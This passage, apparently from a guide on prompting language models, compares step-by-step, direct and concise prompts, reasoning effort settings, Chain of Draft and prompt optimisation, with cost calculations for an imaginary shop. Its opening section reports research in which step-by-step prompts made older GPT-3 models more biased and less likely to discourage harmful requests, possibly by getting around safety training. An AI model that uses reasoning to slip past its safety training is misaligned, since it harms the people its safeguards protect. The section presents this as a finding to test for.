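Early experiments showed that step-by-step prompts could also make answers more biased or harmful. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with and without the sentence "Let's think step by step". To test for bias, they used three sets of questions that could not be answered from the information given, so the right answer was always some form of "unknown".

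One question was which of two sentences was more accurate. They were identical except that one described a shop clerk as elderly and the other as a teenager. When the model answered directly, it said it could not tell. When it reasoned step by step, it chose the sentence about the elderly clerk, on the grounds that it was more specific.

Across the three models, step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of "unknown" answers by an average of 8.8 points. The share fell by 11 points for text-davinci-001, the oldest model, and by about 18 for text-davinci-002, but rose by 2 for text-davinci-003. The effect also depended heavily on prompt format. On one test, step-by-step reasoning lowered text-davinci-001's score by 28.7 points with one format and raised it by 3.6 with another.

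Shaikh and colleagues also had text-davinci-002 generate questions asking for help with harmful behavior, kept 200 after removing repetitive ones, and counted how often the models discouraged the behavior. The two older models did so less than 20% of the time, whether they answered directly or step by step. The newest, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further on human preferences, did so in 78% of its direct answers but only 25% of its step-by-step answers. That drop accounts for almost all of the average loss of 19.4 points across the three models.

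They suggested, but did not test, that asking a model to think lets it get around its safety training. They also read 50 answers from each of the three bias tests, all of which had become biased when text-davinci-002 wrote steps. The model explicitly used the stereotype in its steps in 45% of these answers, and invented stereotyped details in 37%. Writing steps may let a model make up a reason for choosing an answer when it should say that it does not know.

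The problem shrank when the prompt told the model to treat people equally and to choose "unknown" if it lacked information. Reasoning step by step then lowered text-davinci-003's score by only about one point, though text-davinci-002 still lost 11.8 points. Shaikh and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Ganguli and colleagues suggesting that asking a model to think about how to avoid bias may make its answers less biased. The original results come from models that are long out of use, so they do not predict how a current model will behave. They are still a reason to test its refusals and biases under the exact prompt it will receive.

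### A rule for choosing

A prompt should ask for steps if working out a typical answer consists of exact operations that build on earlier results, such as calculations, deductions or changes to a list. If a program could carry out those operations, it is often better to have the model write the program and then run it, especially when the numbers are large.

A direct answer is the better starting point when step-by-step reasoning would only restate the question, recall a fact or justify an impression, or when the writing has to meet strict limits on length or wording. The evidence for these cases is weaker, so it is worth comparing both prompts on a sample of real questions before choosing one. Three tasks from an imaginary online shop illustrate this rule.

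A model should write out the steps when it calculates an invoice, because each amount depends on the one before. For example, a customer buys 14 boxes at $18 each, and the shop takes 15% off the part of the price above $200, then adds 20% tax. The boxes cost $252. The discount is 15% of $52, or $7.80, which leaves $244.20. The tax on that is $48.84, so the total is $293.04. For thousands of invoices, the model should write one program and reuse it.

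If a shop wants to know whether a message is a complaint, the model should answer directly, because there is nothing to calculate and written steps would mostly repeat the message. If the shop also wants to know whether the customer is still within the 30-day return period, the model has to work with dates, and steps become worthwhile for that question.

Suppose a shop wants a product description of at most 40 words, all in lowercase and without commas. A model that plans the content first may go over the limit or add a helpful remark with a comma in it. The shop should ask for the description directly, check the three requirements with a program, and send any failing text back to the model with the broken rule named.

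## Prompting models that already reason

Most of the gains described so far came from models that would otherwise have answered immediately. A reasoning model writes out its steps without a trigger sentence such as "Let's think step by step", usually in separate text that the user may not see. The prompt still has to describe the problem and the kind of answer the user wants. A setting outside the prompt mostly controls how much the model reasons.

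### What a trigger sentence adds

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested five ordinary models and three reasoning models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. One prompt asked for the answer without any explanation or thinking, and another said "Think step by step." The table shows the average gain in accuracy from the second prompt over the first, for the models whose results they single out.

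| Model | Type | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | +13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | +11.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | +4.4 points (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 points |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 points |

The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer with the step-by-step prompt, or about 10 to 20 extra seconds per question. Even the ordinary models' gains overstate the benefit most users would see, because they were measured against a prompt that forbade explanation. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction, many of those models wrote a short chain of reasoning anyway.

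Asking each question 25 times also showed how reliable the answers were. The share of questions that a model got right all 25 times rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell for the other ordinary models, including by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also fell by 13.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model.

Written reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it answers correctly every time. Suppose a model that answers directly always gets 50 easy questions right and gets 50 hard ones right 20% of the time, for an average of 60%. With written steps, it gets the hard questions right 50% of the time but the easy ones only 98% of the time, so the average rises to 74%. If each question is asked 25 times, the chance of answering a given easy question correctly every time is now 0.98²⁵, or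 about 60%, so the number of questions with a perfect record drops from 50 to about 30. For a service that answers the same routine question thousands of times, this consistency may matter more than the average.

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice tests, using the same rule to read all the answers. They ran every technique on eight models without built-in reasoning and on four open-weight models with reasoning turned on. The table gives average accuracy for six of the techniques. The two columns come from different models, so only differences within a column show the effect of a prompt.

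| Prompt | No built-in reasoning | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter only | 48.3% | 70.8% |
| "Let me think step by step" | 52.7% | 70.7% |
| Gather information, plan, then solve | 52.9% | 70.3% |
| Write similar questions first, then answer | 53.0% | 70.5% |
| Question repeated | 47.1% | 70.5% |
| Write a background document first, then answer | 47.2% | 67.9% |

With built-in reasoning off, each of the five techniques that asked for reasoning raised accuracy by about four points, and the differences among them were small enough to be chance. With it on, none of the five made a measurable difference, and the only technique with a clear effect was writing a background document first, which lowered accuracy by about three points. Preet and colleagues point out that this technique replaces the question's context, whereas the others add to it.

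Preet and colleagues also turned reasoning on and off while asking for only the answer letter. Turning it on raised GPT-5.4's score from 61.2% to 73.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 68.1% to 70.2%. They conclude that enabling reasoning matters much more than the choice of prompt. That is clear for GPT-5.4, but Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than models without built-in reasoning typically gained from a step-by-step prompt. They also did not try a step-by-step prompt on either model with reasoning off, so such a prompt might have produced part of GPT-5.4's 12.7-point gain.

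Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 reasoning tokens improved four models' scores by only 0.5 to 2.1 points. On average, each model used only 7% to 20% of the larger limit.

All of these results come from multiple-choice tests and from models older than the flagships of late 2026. They suggest that a trigger sentence is unlikely to improve a reasoning model's score by much, but it could still raise or lower the score by two or three points.

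### Rules and examples that stop helping

Longer instructions can do more harm than a redundant sentence. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared an ordinary step-by-step prompt on GSM8K with a stricter one that told the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and not to apply outside common sense. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the strict prompt and 93 with the ordinary one. GPT-5, tested on 1,317 problems, did worse with the strict prompt, solving 94.0% compared with 96.4% for the ordinary one. It also solved 94.0% with no instruction.

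Khan argues that rules that keep a weaker model from making unwarranted assumptions can make a stronger one read problems too literally. In one of Khan's examples, a shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt, then another 10% off the sale price. The final price is $27, but under the strict rules GPT-5 stopped at $30, on the grounds that the problem never gave the sale price as a number.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. In the most favourable case, the strict prompt fixed four of GPT-4o's answers and spoiled none, but if the two prompts were equally good, all four differences would favour the same prompt one time in eight. The loss on GPT-5 is too large to be chance, but Khan identifies the model as a preview from October 2024, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. One of the examples presented as GPT-4o failing with the ordinary prompt ends in the correct answer. The study is a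 good reason to retest old rules on a new model, but it does not establish that stronger models do better with fewer rules.

Worked examples can also make a reasoning model's answers worse. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that few-shot prompts consistently lowered R1's performance, and recommended describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for its o-series models, advises trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few only if the output has complex requirements. It warns that examples that do not closely match the instructions may produce poor results. It also says that telling these models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder them.

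Anthropic still recommends examples for its current models, describing them in *Prompting best practices* as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. This could be compatible with DeepSeek's finding if examples help by showing what the answer should look like but hurt by suggesting a worse method than the model would choose itself. That would also fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that examples rarely improved newer models' mathematics. No one seems to have tested this explanation directly on reasoning models.

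### Settings for how much a model reasons

Application developers now control reasoning mainly through a setting sent with the prompt. OpenAI calls it reasoning effort and lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels, and Google offers "thinking levels" such as low, medium and high. A higher level generally uses more reasoning tokens, takes longer and costs more.

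In what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, the model decides when and how much to reason based on the effort level and the difficulty of the request, so its reasoning can vary between questions at the same level. Most current Claude models answer easy questions directly, even when thinking is "always on". Claude Fable 5.2 is an exception because at high effort, its default, it reasons before almost every reply.

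Many of the strongest models no longer have a setting to turn reasoning off. The table draws on the three companies' documentation from August to early December 2026.

| Company | Reasoning cannot be off | Reasoning can be off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5, at high effort or below |
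| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where off is the default |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the OpenAI models that accept "none", and Anthropic describes the setting for Claude Opus 5 in an earlier migration guide. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash starting at "low".

The effort setting can affect more than reasoning. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that a higher level in this programming tool also leads the model to read more files, check more of its work and get further through a task before consulting the user.

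A cap on reply length is a poor substitute for a lower effort level. Reasoning tokens count toward the cap, so a model can reach it before writing any of the answer, and the customer still pays for those tokens. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying a model. Google advises lowering the thinking level instead of setting a small cap.

Evaluators also can no longer use Ariel and colleagues' forced baseline on every model. It requires them to write the start of the model's reply, and Anthropic's service has rejected such requests for all new Claude models since version 4.6.

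### Models that reason when told not to

Telling a model in the prompt not to reason is becoming less reliable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, the same kind of line did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Anthropic recommends deleting these lines and lowering the effort level.

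Even when a model has a setting that turns reasoning off, the setting may only move the reasoning from the separate channel into the visible answer. Lei and colleagues call this thinking inertia and saw it in almost all answers to open-ended mathematics questions.

The text counted as reasoning only if it contained something like a calculation, a comparison or a deduction that addressed the question. Restating the question or asserting an answer was not enough. GPT-5.5 judged the text without being shown which model had written it or under which prompt. On a sample of 600 replies, it agreed with five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

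Suppressing the visible steps made the answers worse when the question required a calculation. Lei and colleagues told five models with reasoning off to give the final answer without any reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, the share of bare answers rose from almost none to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed at about 85%. Four models also had to continue from an opening that led straight into the answer box, and the researchers scored whatever stood in that first box:

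| Type of question | Reasoning off | Reply begins at the answer box |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 83.8% | 32.8% |

The losses were largest where the model had to construct the answer itself, as one would expect if the visible steps stored intermediate results. However, the study examined only what the models wrote, not their internal computation. Within MMLU, the models gave bare answers least often in science and mathematics, where they were most accurate, so writing out steps does not indicate that a model is struggling.

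*AlphaOne* (2025) reported an earlier form of the problem. In its experiments, inserting the marker that normally ends a model's reasoning phase usually failed to stop a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from R1 from reasoning. The model often started again with "Wait", and it took several insertions to get an answer.

The old trigger sentence "Think step by step" is still useful when reasoning is turned off. When Lei and colleagues added it, most of the models went back to writing explicit steps, including on many yes-or-no questions they had been answering directly. GPT-5.4 mostly kept giving bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

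### What still belongs in the prompt

For its reasoning models, OpenAI recommends stating the task, the constraints and the desired form of the output, without prescribing every intermediate step. For long tasks, it also recommends defining what counts as finished and how the model should check its work. Anthropic likewise advises being specific about format and constraints, and giving the reason for any unusual constraint. For example, if a prompt forbids ellipses because software will read the reply aloud, it should include that reason. In 2025, Anthropic suggested starting with general instructions and adding step-by-step ones only to fix problems.

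The companies publish few measurements to support this advice, but the reason for it is simple. A model can work out a method without instructions, but the prompt must supply details such as a shop's discount policy or the format its software expects. Suppose the imaginary online shop's old invoice prompt reads: "You are an expert accountant. Think step by step. First add up the items, then work out the discount, then the tax." For a reasoning model, a better prompt would be: "Calculate the total for this order. Take 15% off the part of the price above $200, then add 20% tax. Round to the nearest cent. Return only the number, or the word MISSING if an item has no price." The new version drops the role and the trigger sentence and adds the shop's rates, discount threshold and output format. It keeps the order of discount and tax because that is part of the shop's policy.

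Deciding whether to put the trigger sentence back requires a larger test than many people expect. Suppose the sentence corrects 5% of a model's answers and makes another 3% wrong, for a net gain of 2 percentage points. The variance of the per-question differences is then about 0.08, and a 95% confidence interval for the gain excludes zero only with at least about 765 questions. With 100 questions, the interval would run from −3.5 to 7.5 points. A team that cannot run a test that large should leave the sentence out, since its benefit is uncertain and it may add to the cost of every reply.

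The effort level is also worth testing, because it probably has a larger effect than the wording on both accuracy and cost. OpenAI advised developers moving to GPT-5.6 from the models just before it to try both their existing level and the one below it on representative tasks, since the newer model could often do as well with fewer tokens.

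## Shortening the steps

A user can save time and money by lowering a reasoning model's effort setting or asking for shorter steps in the prompt. Much of an ordinary chain seems unnecessary. When Chen and colleagues hid all the letters in GPT-OSS-120B's finished chains, the model answered AIME questions at least as well as before. But the model had already written those chains in full, whereas a prompt that asks for brevity changes what the model writes and can remove results it needs.

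### Four ways to ask for less

The survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) lists the wording of many such prompts. They mainly differ in what they limit.

| What the prompt limits | Typical wording | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Length in general | "Be concise." | The model |
| The whole answer | "use at most k words" | The user, with one number for every question |
| The whole answer, question by question | "use less than [budget] tokens" | The model, which estimates a budget in an earlier call |
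| Each step | "5 words at most" | The user, who leaves the number of steps open |

In TALE-EP, the model first estimates the smallest number of tokens needed for a complete and accurate response to the question. A second prompt then asks it to reason step by step within that budget. Harder questions should get larger budgets, but each question now takes two calls to the model.

Xu and colleagues developed Chain of Draft, which limits the length of each step, partly because they saw problems with limiting the whole answer. Different tasks need different limits, and models often write far more than an unrealistically small limit allows. With a limit per step, a model can still take as many steps as the problem requires.

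Asking a model to be concise and showing it a short example can halve the length of its answers. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, compared two prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten tests. One prompt asked for step-by-step thinking and showed one example with a detailed solution. The other added "Be concise." and showed a shorter solution. The second prompt shortened GPT-3.5's answers by 48% and GPT-4's by 50%, with no significant change in overall accuracy.

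That average includes a large loss for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy on the two mathematics tests fell by about 28%. GPT-4's accuracy on them did not change significantly. The total cost fell less than the length of the answers did: 22% for GPT-3.5 and 23% for GPT-4, because OpenAI charged for the question and the example as well as the answer. Since Renze and Guven changed both the instruction and the example, their results do not show which change shortened the answers.

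Larger models seem to shorten their answers more when asked to be brief. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same brevity instructions cut large models' median answer length by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, but shortened small models' answers by only 15%.

### Chain of Draft

The prompt for Chain of Draft begins "Think step by step, but only keep a minimum draft for each thinking step". It then limits each draft to five words and asks for the answer at the end, after the separator "####". In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues also included worked examples with drafts they wrote by hand. For comparison, they used examples with the full steps from Wei and colleagues, and examples with only the answers.

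They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K, on questions about dates and about sports, and on Wei and colleagues' coin task.

| Test and model | Direct answer | Full steps | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 95.4%, 205 tokens | 91.1%, 44 tokens |
| GSM8K, Claude | 64.6% | 95.8%, 190 tokens | 91.4%, 40 tokens |
| Dates, GPT-4o | 72.6% | 90.2%, 76 tokens | 88.1%, 30 tokens |
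| Dates, Claude | 84.3% | 87.0%, 173 tokens | 89.7%, 31 tokens |
| Sports, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 95.9%, 29 tokens | 98.3%, 15 tokens |
| Sports, Claude | 90.6% | 93.2%, 189 tokens | 97.3%, 14 tokens |
| Coins, GPT-4o | 73.2% | 100%, 52 tokens | 100%, 17 tokens |
| Coins, Claude | 85.2% | 100%, 135 tokens | 100%, 19 tokens |

Drafts kept most of the gain from written steps on every test, and in three of the eight rows they were more accurate than full steps. They were also faster. On GSM8K, they cut GPT-4o's time per answer from 4.2 seconds to 1.0 and Claude's from 3.1 to 1.6.

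The paper is best known for reporting that drafts match or beat full steps with as little as 7.6% of the tokens. That figure comes from Claude's answers to the sports questions, where the average fell from 189.4 tokens to 14.3. On GSM8K, drafts used about 21% of the tokens, and both models' accuracy fell by more than four points. Even on the sports questions, the 7.6% is so low mostly because Claude's full steps were wordy. GPT-4o, given the same examples, wrote full steps averaging only 29 tokens, so its drafts used 52% as many.

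Without the worked examples, drafts helped Claude little. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 65.5% with drafts, only 3.6 points better than answering directly, compared with 90.4% with full steps. GPT-4o scored 84.4% with drafts and 94.8% with full steps. Drafts also grew longer without examples, to about 75 tokens for both models. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few or no drafts of this kind in training and so needed examples of useful ones.

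Small models also lost more accuracy than the flagships. Across four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, drafts lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 8 to 27 points compared with full steps. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, for example, fell from 70.7% to 52.5%. That is still far above the 3.9% it scored with direct answers, so a draft can be worthwhile on a small model if the alternative is no steps.

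### When a draft pays for its errors

Whether drafts are worth using depends on what a wrong answer costs. On GSM8K, drafts saved GPT-4o 161 tokens per question and produced 4.3 more errors per 100 questions. The saving covers the errors only if one error costs less than

161 tokens ÷ 0.043 ≈ 3,750 tokens.

If output costs $10 per million tokens, that is less than four cents. The same calculation for other GSM8K results gives lower limits:

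| Model and prompt | Tokens saved per question | Extra errors per 100 | Highest cost of an error at which drafts pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 161 | 4.3 | 3,750 tokens |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 150 | 4.4 | 3,410 tokens |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 202 | 10.4 | 1,940 tokens |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 175 | 24.9 | 700 tokens |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 97 | 18.2 | 530 tokens |

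Few real arithmetic mistakes are this cheap. A wrong invoice takes somebody several minutes to sort out, so on that task the saving would be far less than the cost of the errors. Drafts make more sense where they cause no measurable loss of accuracy, as on the coin task, or where speed matters more than the price of the tokens. A user waiting for a reply in a live conversation may value the three seconds that GPT-4o saved more than the fraction of a cent. Leaving input tokens out of the calculation also slightly favours full steps, because examples written as drafts are shorter.

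### Does each question need a minimum length?

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, compared 31 prompts on three sets of mathematics questions. Some prompts limited the number of words, letters, tokens or steps. Others restricted the style, for instance by banning proper grammar or allowing only numbers and equations. The table shows accuracy and average response length on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions.

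| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 42%, 10 tokens | 48%, 8 tokens | 43%, 20 tokens |
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 tokens | 81%, 324 tokens | 74%, 552 tokens |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 tokens | 78%, 227 tokens | 77%, 443 tokens |
| Only bullet points | 75%, 185 tokens | 76%, 167 tokens | 70%, 194 tokens |
| Only numbers or equations | 79%, 222 tokens | 77%, 130 tokens | 63%, 304 tokens |
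| No proper grammar | 79%, 189 tokens | 77%, 173 tokens | 68%, 217 tokens |

GPT-4o scored two points lower when it dropped proper grammar and wrote a third as much. No instruction was best for every model, though. Llama scored 11 points lower when it could use only numbers and equations.

When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length, most of the prompts fell close to a single curve for each model and test. They concluded that the length of the steps matters far more than their style. To explain this, they proposed that each question i has a minimum length τᵢ, its token complexity. The model answers correctly when it writes at least τᵢ tokens and incorrectly when it writes fewer. On one MATH-500 question, for example, Claude's answers were right above about 53 tokens and wrong below for all but two of the 31 prompts.

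If the explanation is right, answering every question at the same length wastes tokens. Suppose four questions need 10, 30, 80 and 200 tokens. A model that writes 80 tokens for each solves three, while one that writes exactly what each question needs solves all four with the same total of 320. Lee and colleagues used their estimated minimums to calculate how short GPT-4o's answers could be without losing any question it could solve. On GSM8K the average would be 24 tokens, compared with 190 for "Be concise" and 266 for ordinary steps. On MATH-500 it would be 172, compared with 505 and 635. They doubt that any prompt can reach these figures, because the model would have to know each question's minimum in advance.

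The evidence for sharp minimums is weaker than it looks, because Lee and colleagues checked each question's threshold against the same 31 answers they had used to fit it. The thresholds correctly classified answers as right or wrong at least 89.8% of the time for every model and test. But a question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, fits such a rule perfectly without providing any evidence for it.

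The results of Xu and colleagues also conflict with the idea that length matters much more than content. With examples, Claude's drafts on GSM8K averaged 40 tokens and were 91.4% correct. Without examples, they averaged 74 tokens and were 65.5% correct. Lee and colleagues put Claude's average minimum on GSM8K at 18 tokens, so the longer drafts should have had enough room. Some of the loss might come from answers whose format the scoring program could not read, but it seems more likely that Claude filled its drafts with the wrong things. A minimum length is still plausible as a rough rule for reasonable steps, since a model has to write down some intermediate results, but having enough space does not guarantee that the model will write them down.

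**Matching the length to the question.** TALE-EP tries to exploit differences in difficulty by asking the model to guess a token budget for each question, but Lee and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than simpler prompts. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, GPT-4o used more tokens with TALE-EP than when told to avoid proper grammar, and was a little less accurate. Guessing a budget added little because the model already wrote longer answers to harder questions without being asked. Under both prompts, the lengths of its answers correlated about equally well with the estimated minimum lengths the questions required (rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.54).

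Checking the answer worked much better. Lee and colleagues first had the model answer directly, and asked for longer steps only when the answer was wrong. This came close to the best trade-off they had calculated. The method required a perfect check, which they had because they knew the correct answers. Users have a similar check when a program can test the result, for example by running reliable tests on code or substituting a solution back into an equation.

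The same approach could be applied to drafts. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's drafts averaged 44 tokens and failed on 8.9% of questions. If a perfect check sent only the failures on to full steps, which averaged 205 tokens, the overall average would be about 44 + 0.089 × 205 = 62 tokens, or 70% less than using full steps on every question. Accuracy would be at least as high as with full steps, because each question the draft gets wrong would still get a full attempt. The failures are probably harder than average and would need somewhat longer chains, so the real saving would be a little smaller.

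### Drafts for programming

Drafts save less when much of the reply is not reasoning. Yang (2025), in *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering*, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write patches (code changes) to fix 300 real problems from open-source software projects. One draft, for a fault in a web framework, had steps such as "Find validation method" and "Need intersection check". Yang also tried four versions with more structure, including one that made the model assess and refine its first draft.

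| Prompt | Average tokens | Average time | Quality score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 277 | 5.0 s | 6.5 |
| Full steps | 1,188 | 17.6 s | 8.7 |
| Plain drafts | 658 | 10.7 s | 8.2 |
| Drafts with an assessment and refinement | 797 | 12.8 s | 8.6 |

Plain drafts used 55.4% as many tokens as full steps. Yang contrasts this with 7.6% for mathematics and attributes the difference to the complexity and precision of software work. But the 7.6% came from sports questions, and the figure for the math problems in GSM8K was 21%. Drafting also doesn't shorten the patch, which takes about 277 tokens when the model writes nothing else. If the patch is that long under every prompt, drafts used about 42% as many tokens as full steps for the reasoning itself. The remaining gap between software and mathematics is much smaller than Yang suggests.

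The quality scores are the weakest part of the study. They cover only about 50 problems, and a language model assigned them based on criteria such as the patches' correctness and maintainability. Yang did not run the projects' tests, which would have shown whether each patch fixed the fault. The study is therefore good evidence that drafts shorten replies about code, but it shows little about how often the shorter reasoning leads to broken patches. Yang also describes cases where the shorter reasoning missed something important, such as related parts of a system that a change would affect.

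### Brevity prompts on reasoning models

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens for one question, so shortening its reasoning can save more, but prompts control the length less well. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested prompts that requested a token budget on two Qwen3 models, using GSM8K questions. The 8-billion-parameter model used an average of 433 reasoning tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Accuracy was about the same under every budget. The models seem to have used a length that suited the problem, which the request moved only part of the way towards the target.

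Asking for more reasoning also has a limited effect. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the best prompt for maximum effort lengthened several models' chains by only 10% to 15% on average. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that a prompt can influence the length of reasoning on programming tasks but cannot reliably enforce a limit.

Shorter reasoning might even be better. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that accuracy first rises with the length of the chain and then falls, in R1 as well as in Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. Long chains are also more often wrong among several answers to the same question, so the difficulty of the questions can explain at most part of the pattern. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), choosing the shortest of several chains improved accuracy on mathematics tests by an average of 2.2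 to 15.7 points over choosing one at random, while choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points.

These comparisons do not show that asking for brevity would help. A chain may be long because the model made a mistake and kept trying to correct it, in which case the mistake caused the length. Telling the model to stop sooner would then save tokens without making the answer right, and might cut off some attempts that would have succeeded.

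In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested two brevity prompts, Chain of Draft and TALE-EP, on difficult mathematics questions. They used GPT-OSS-120B and ByteDance's Doubao, and sorted the questions by how long each model reasoned with an ordinary prompt. On questions where GPT-OSS-120B had used more than about 10,000 tokens with the ordinary prompt, both brevity prompts made it less accurate. Chain of Draft also often did badly on the hardest questions with five other models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

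GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 1,257 tokens per question, so probably few questions took more than 10,000, and the size of the loss is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which finds a short note on how to solve similar problems and adds it to the prompt. The drafting instruction doesn't seem to be harmful in every prompt. Of the five wordings they compared for the prompt containing these notes, the one that asked for five-word drafts gave GPT-OSS-120B its highest accuracy. The model may do better with terse steps when it doesn't have to find the approach itself.

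For open-weight models, software can end the reasoning directly. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* inserted the marker that ends the reasoning phase once a model reached a set number of tokens, then let it write its answer. This controlled the length better than a prompt did. Most models' accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then levelled off. The best limit varied too much between models and tasks for one number to suit them all.

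A fixed limit is the same for easy and hard questions. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. At natural breaks in the reasoning, such as a new paragraph or the word "Wait", the method makes the model fill in a final answer and records the average probability of the answer's tokens. It stops the reasoning if the probability is high enough, or if low readings have accumulated without improving. The second rule matters because failed attempts tend to be long. On AIME questions, Qwen3-4B's correct chains averaged 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000. The method cut total token use by 25% to 50% compared with full reasoning. It often saved tokens even with a Chain of Draft prompt, so the prompt had not removed all the waste.

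Training can also shorten reasoning. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a model based on Qwen3.5-9B and trained to reason more briefly. On two sets of problems, its chains averaged 8,229 tokens, compared with 12,643 for the original model. About 86% of the reduction came from text written after the answer was already fixed, which fell from 7,506 tokens to 3,692. The reasoning before that point shrank by only 12%. Some useful reasoning was lost too, but accuracy on the other test sets stayed within a point of the original model's. This suggests that the safest tokens to remove are at the end of a chain, whereas a limit of five words per step applies from the first step on.

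### Finding the shortest safe prompt

The published results depend so much on the model, the examples and the questions that a user has to run a test. A simple procedure is enough:

1. Collect several hundred real questions with known answers, including enough of the hard ones.
2. Work out the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, by dividing the value of the tokens saved per question by the cost of one error.
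3. Run the current prompt and a few shorter ones on the same questions. Good candidates are "Be concise", a request for equations only, and drafts with three or four worked examples. For each reply, record whether it is correct, how long it took, and all the tokens billed, including any hidden reasoning.
4. Calculate the difference in accuracy question by question, with its 95% interval. Keep the shortest prompt whose interval lies entirely above the largest acceptable loss.
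5. Check the result separately on the questions that took the most tokens under the current prompt, and confirm the choice on fresh questions.

Suppose the imaginary online shop uses a model to estimate delivery dates. Drafts would save 160 tokens per estimate, or $0.0016 at $10 per million tokens, and each wrong estimate costs the shop 5 cents in staff time on average. The largest acceptable loss in accuracy is therefore 0.0016 ÷ 0.05, or 3.2 percentage points. In a test on 1,000 past orders, full steps get 960 right and drafts get 950. Drafts correct 15 of the wrong answers but get 25 of the right ones wrong. Accuracy falls by 1 point, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.2. Even a 2.2-point loss is within the limit, so the shop can switch to drafts.

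For invoices, where a mistake might cost $5, the same saving would justify an accuracy loss of only 0.032 percentage points, or about three more errors per 10,000 invoices. If the two prompts were equally accurate but disagreed on 4% of the invoices, the shop would need to test about 1.5 million invoices to rule out a larger loss from drafts. It should keep the full steps or have a program do the arithmetic. Full steps also give an employee more to check when a customer disputes the total.

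## Automated search that proposes and scores prompts

Running a few hand-written prompts on the same questions and keeping the best one is a small search. A prompt optimiser automates this process. One language model writes candidate prompts, another answers questions with them, and a program uses the answers' scores to decide which candidates to keep or change. Researchers published the basic designs between 2022 and 2024 and tested them mostly on models that few people still use, so the algorithms are now more useful than the reported scores.

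### The search problem

A task consists of questions Q with correct answers A. Let f(p, Q, A) be the task model's score on one question when it gets prompt p, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best prompt has the highest expected score over all questions of that kind:

p* = the prompt p that maximises E[f(p, Q, A)].

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) set out the problem this way in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. The model's weights stay fixed, so only the prompt can change. An optimiser cannot compute a prompt's expected score exactly, so it has to estimate the score from a sample of questions. It also cannot calculate which change of wording would help, because an online service returns only text, so it has to guess and test.

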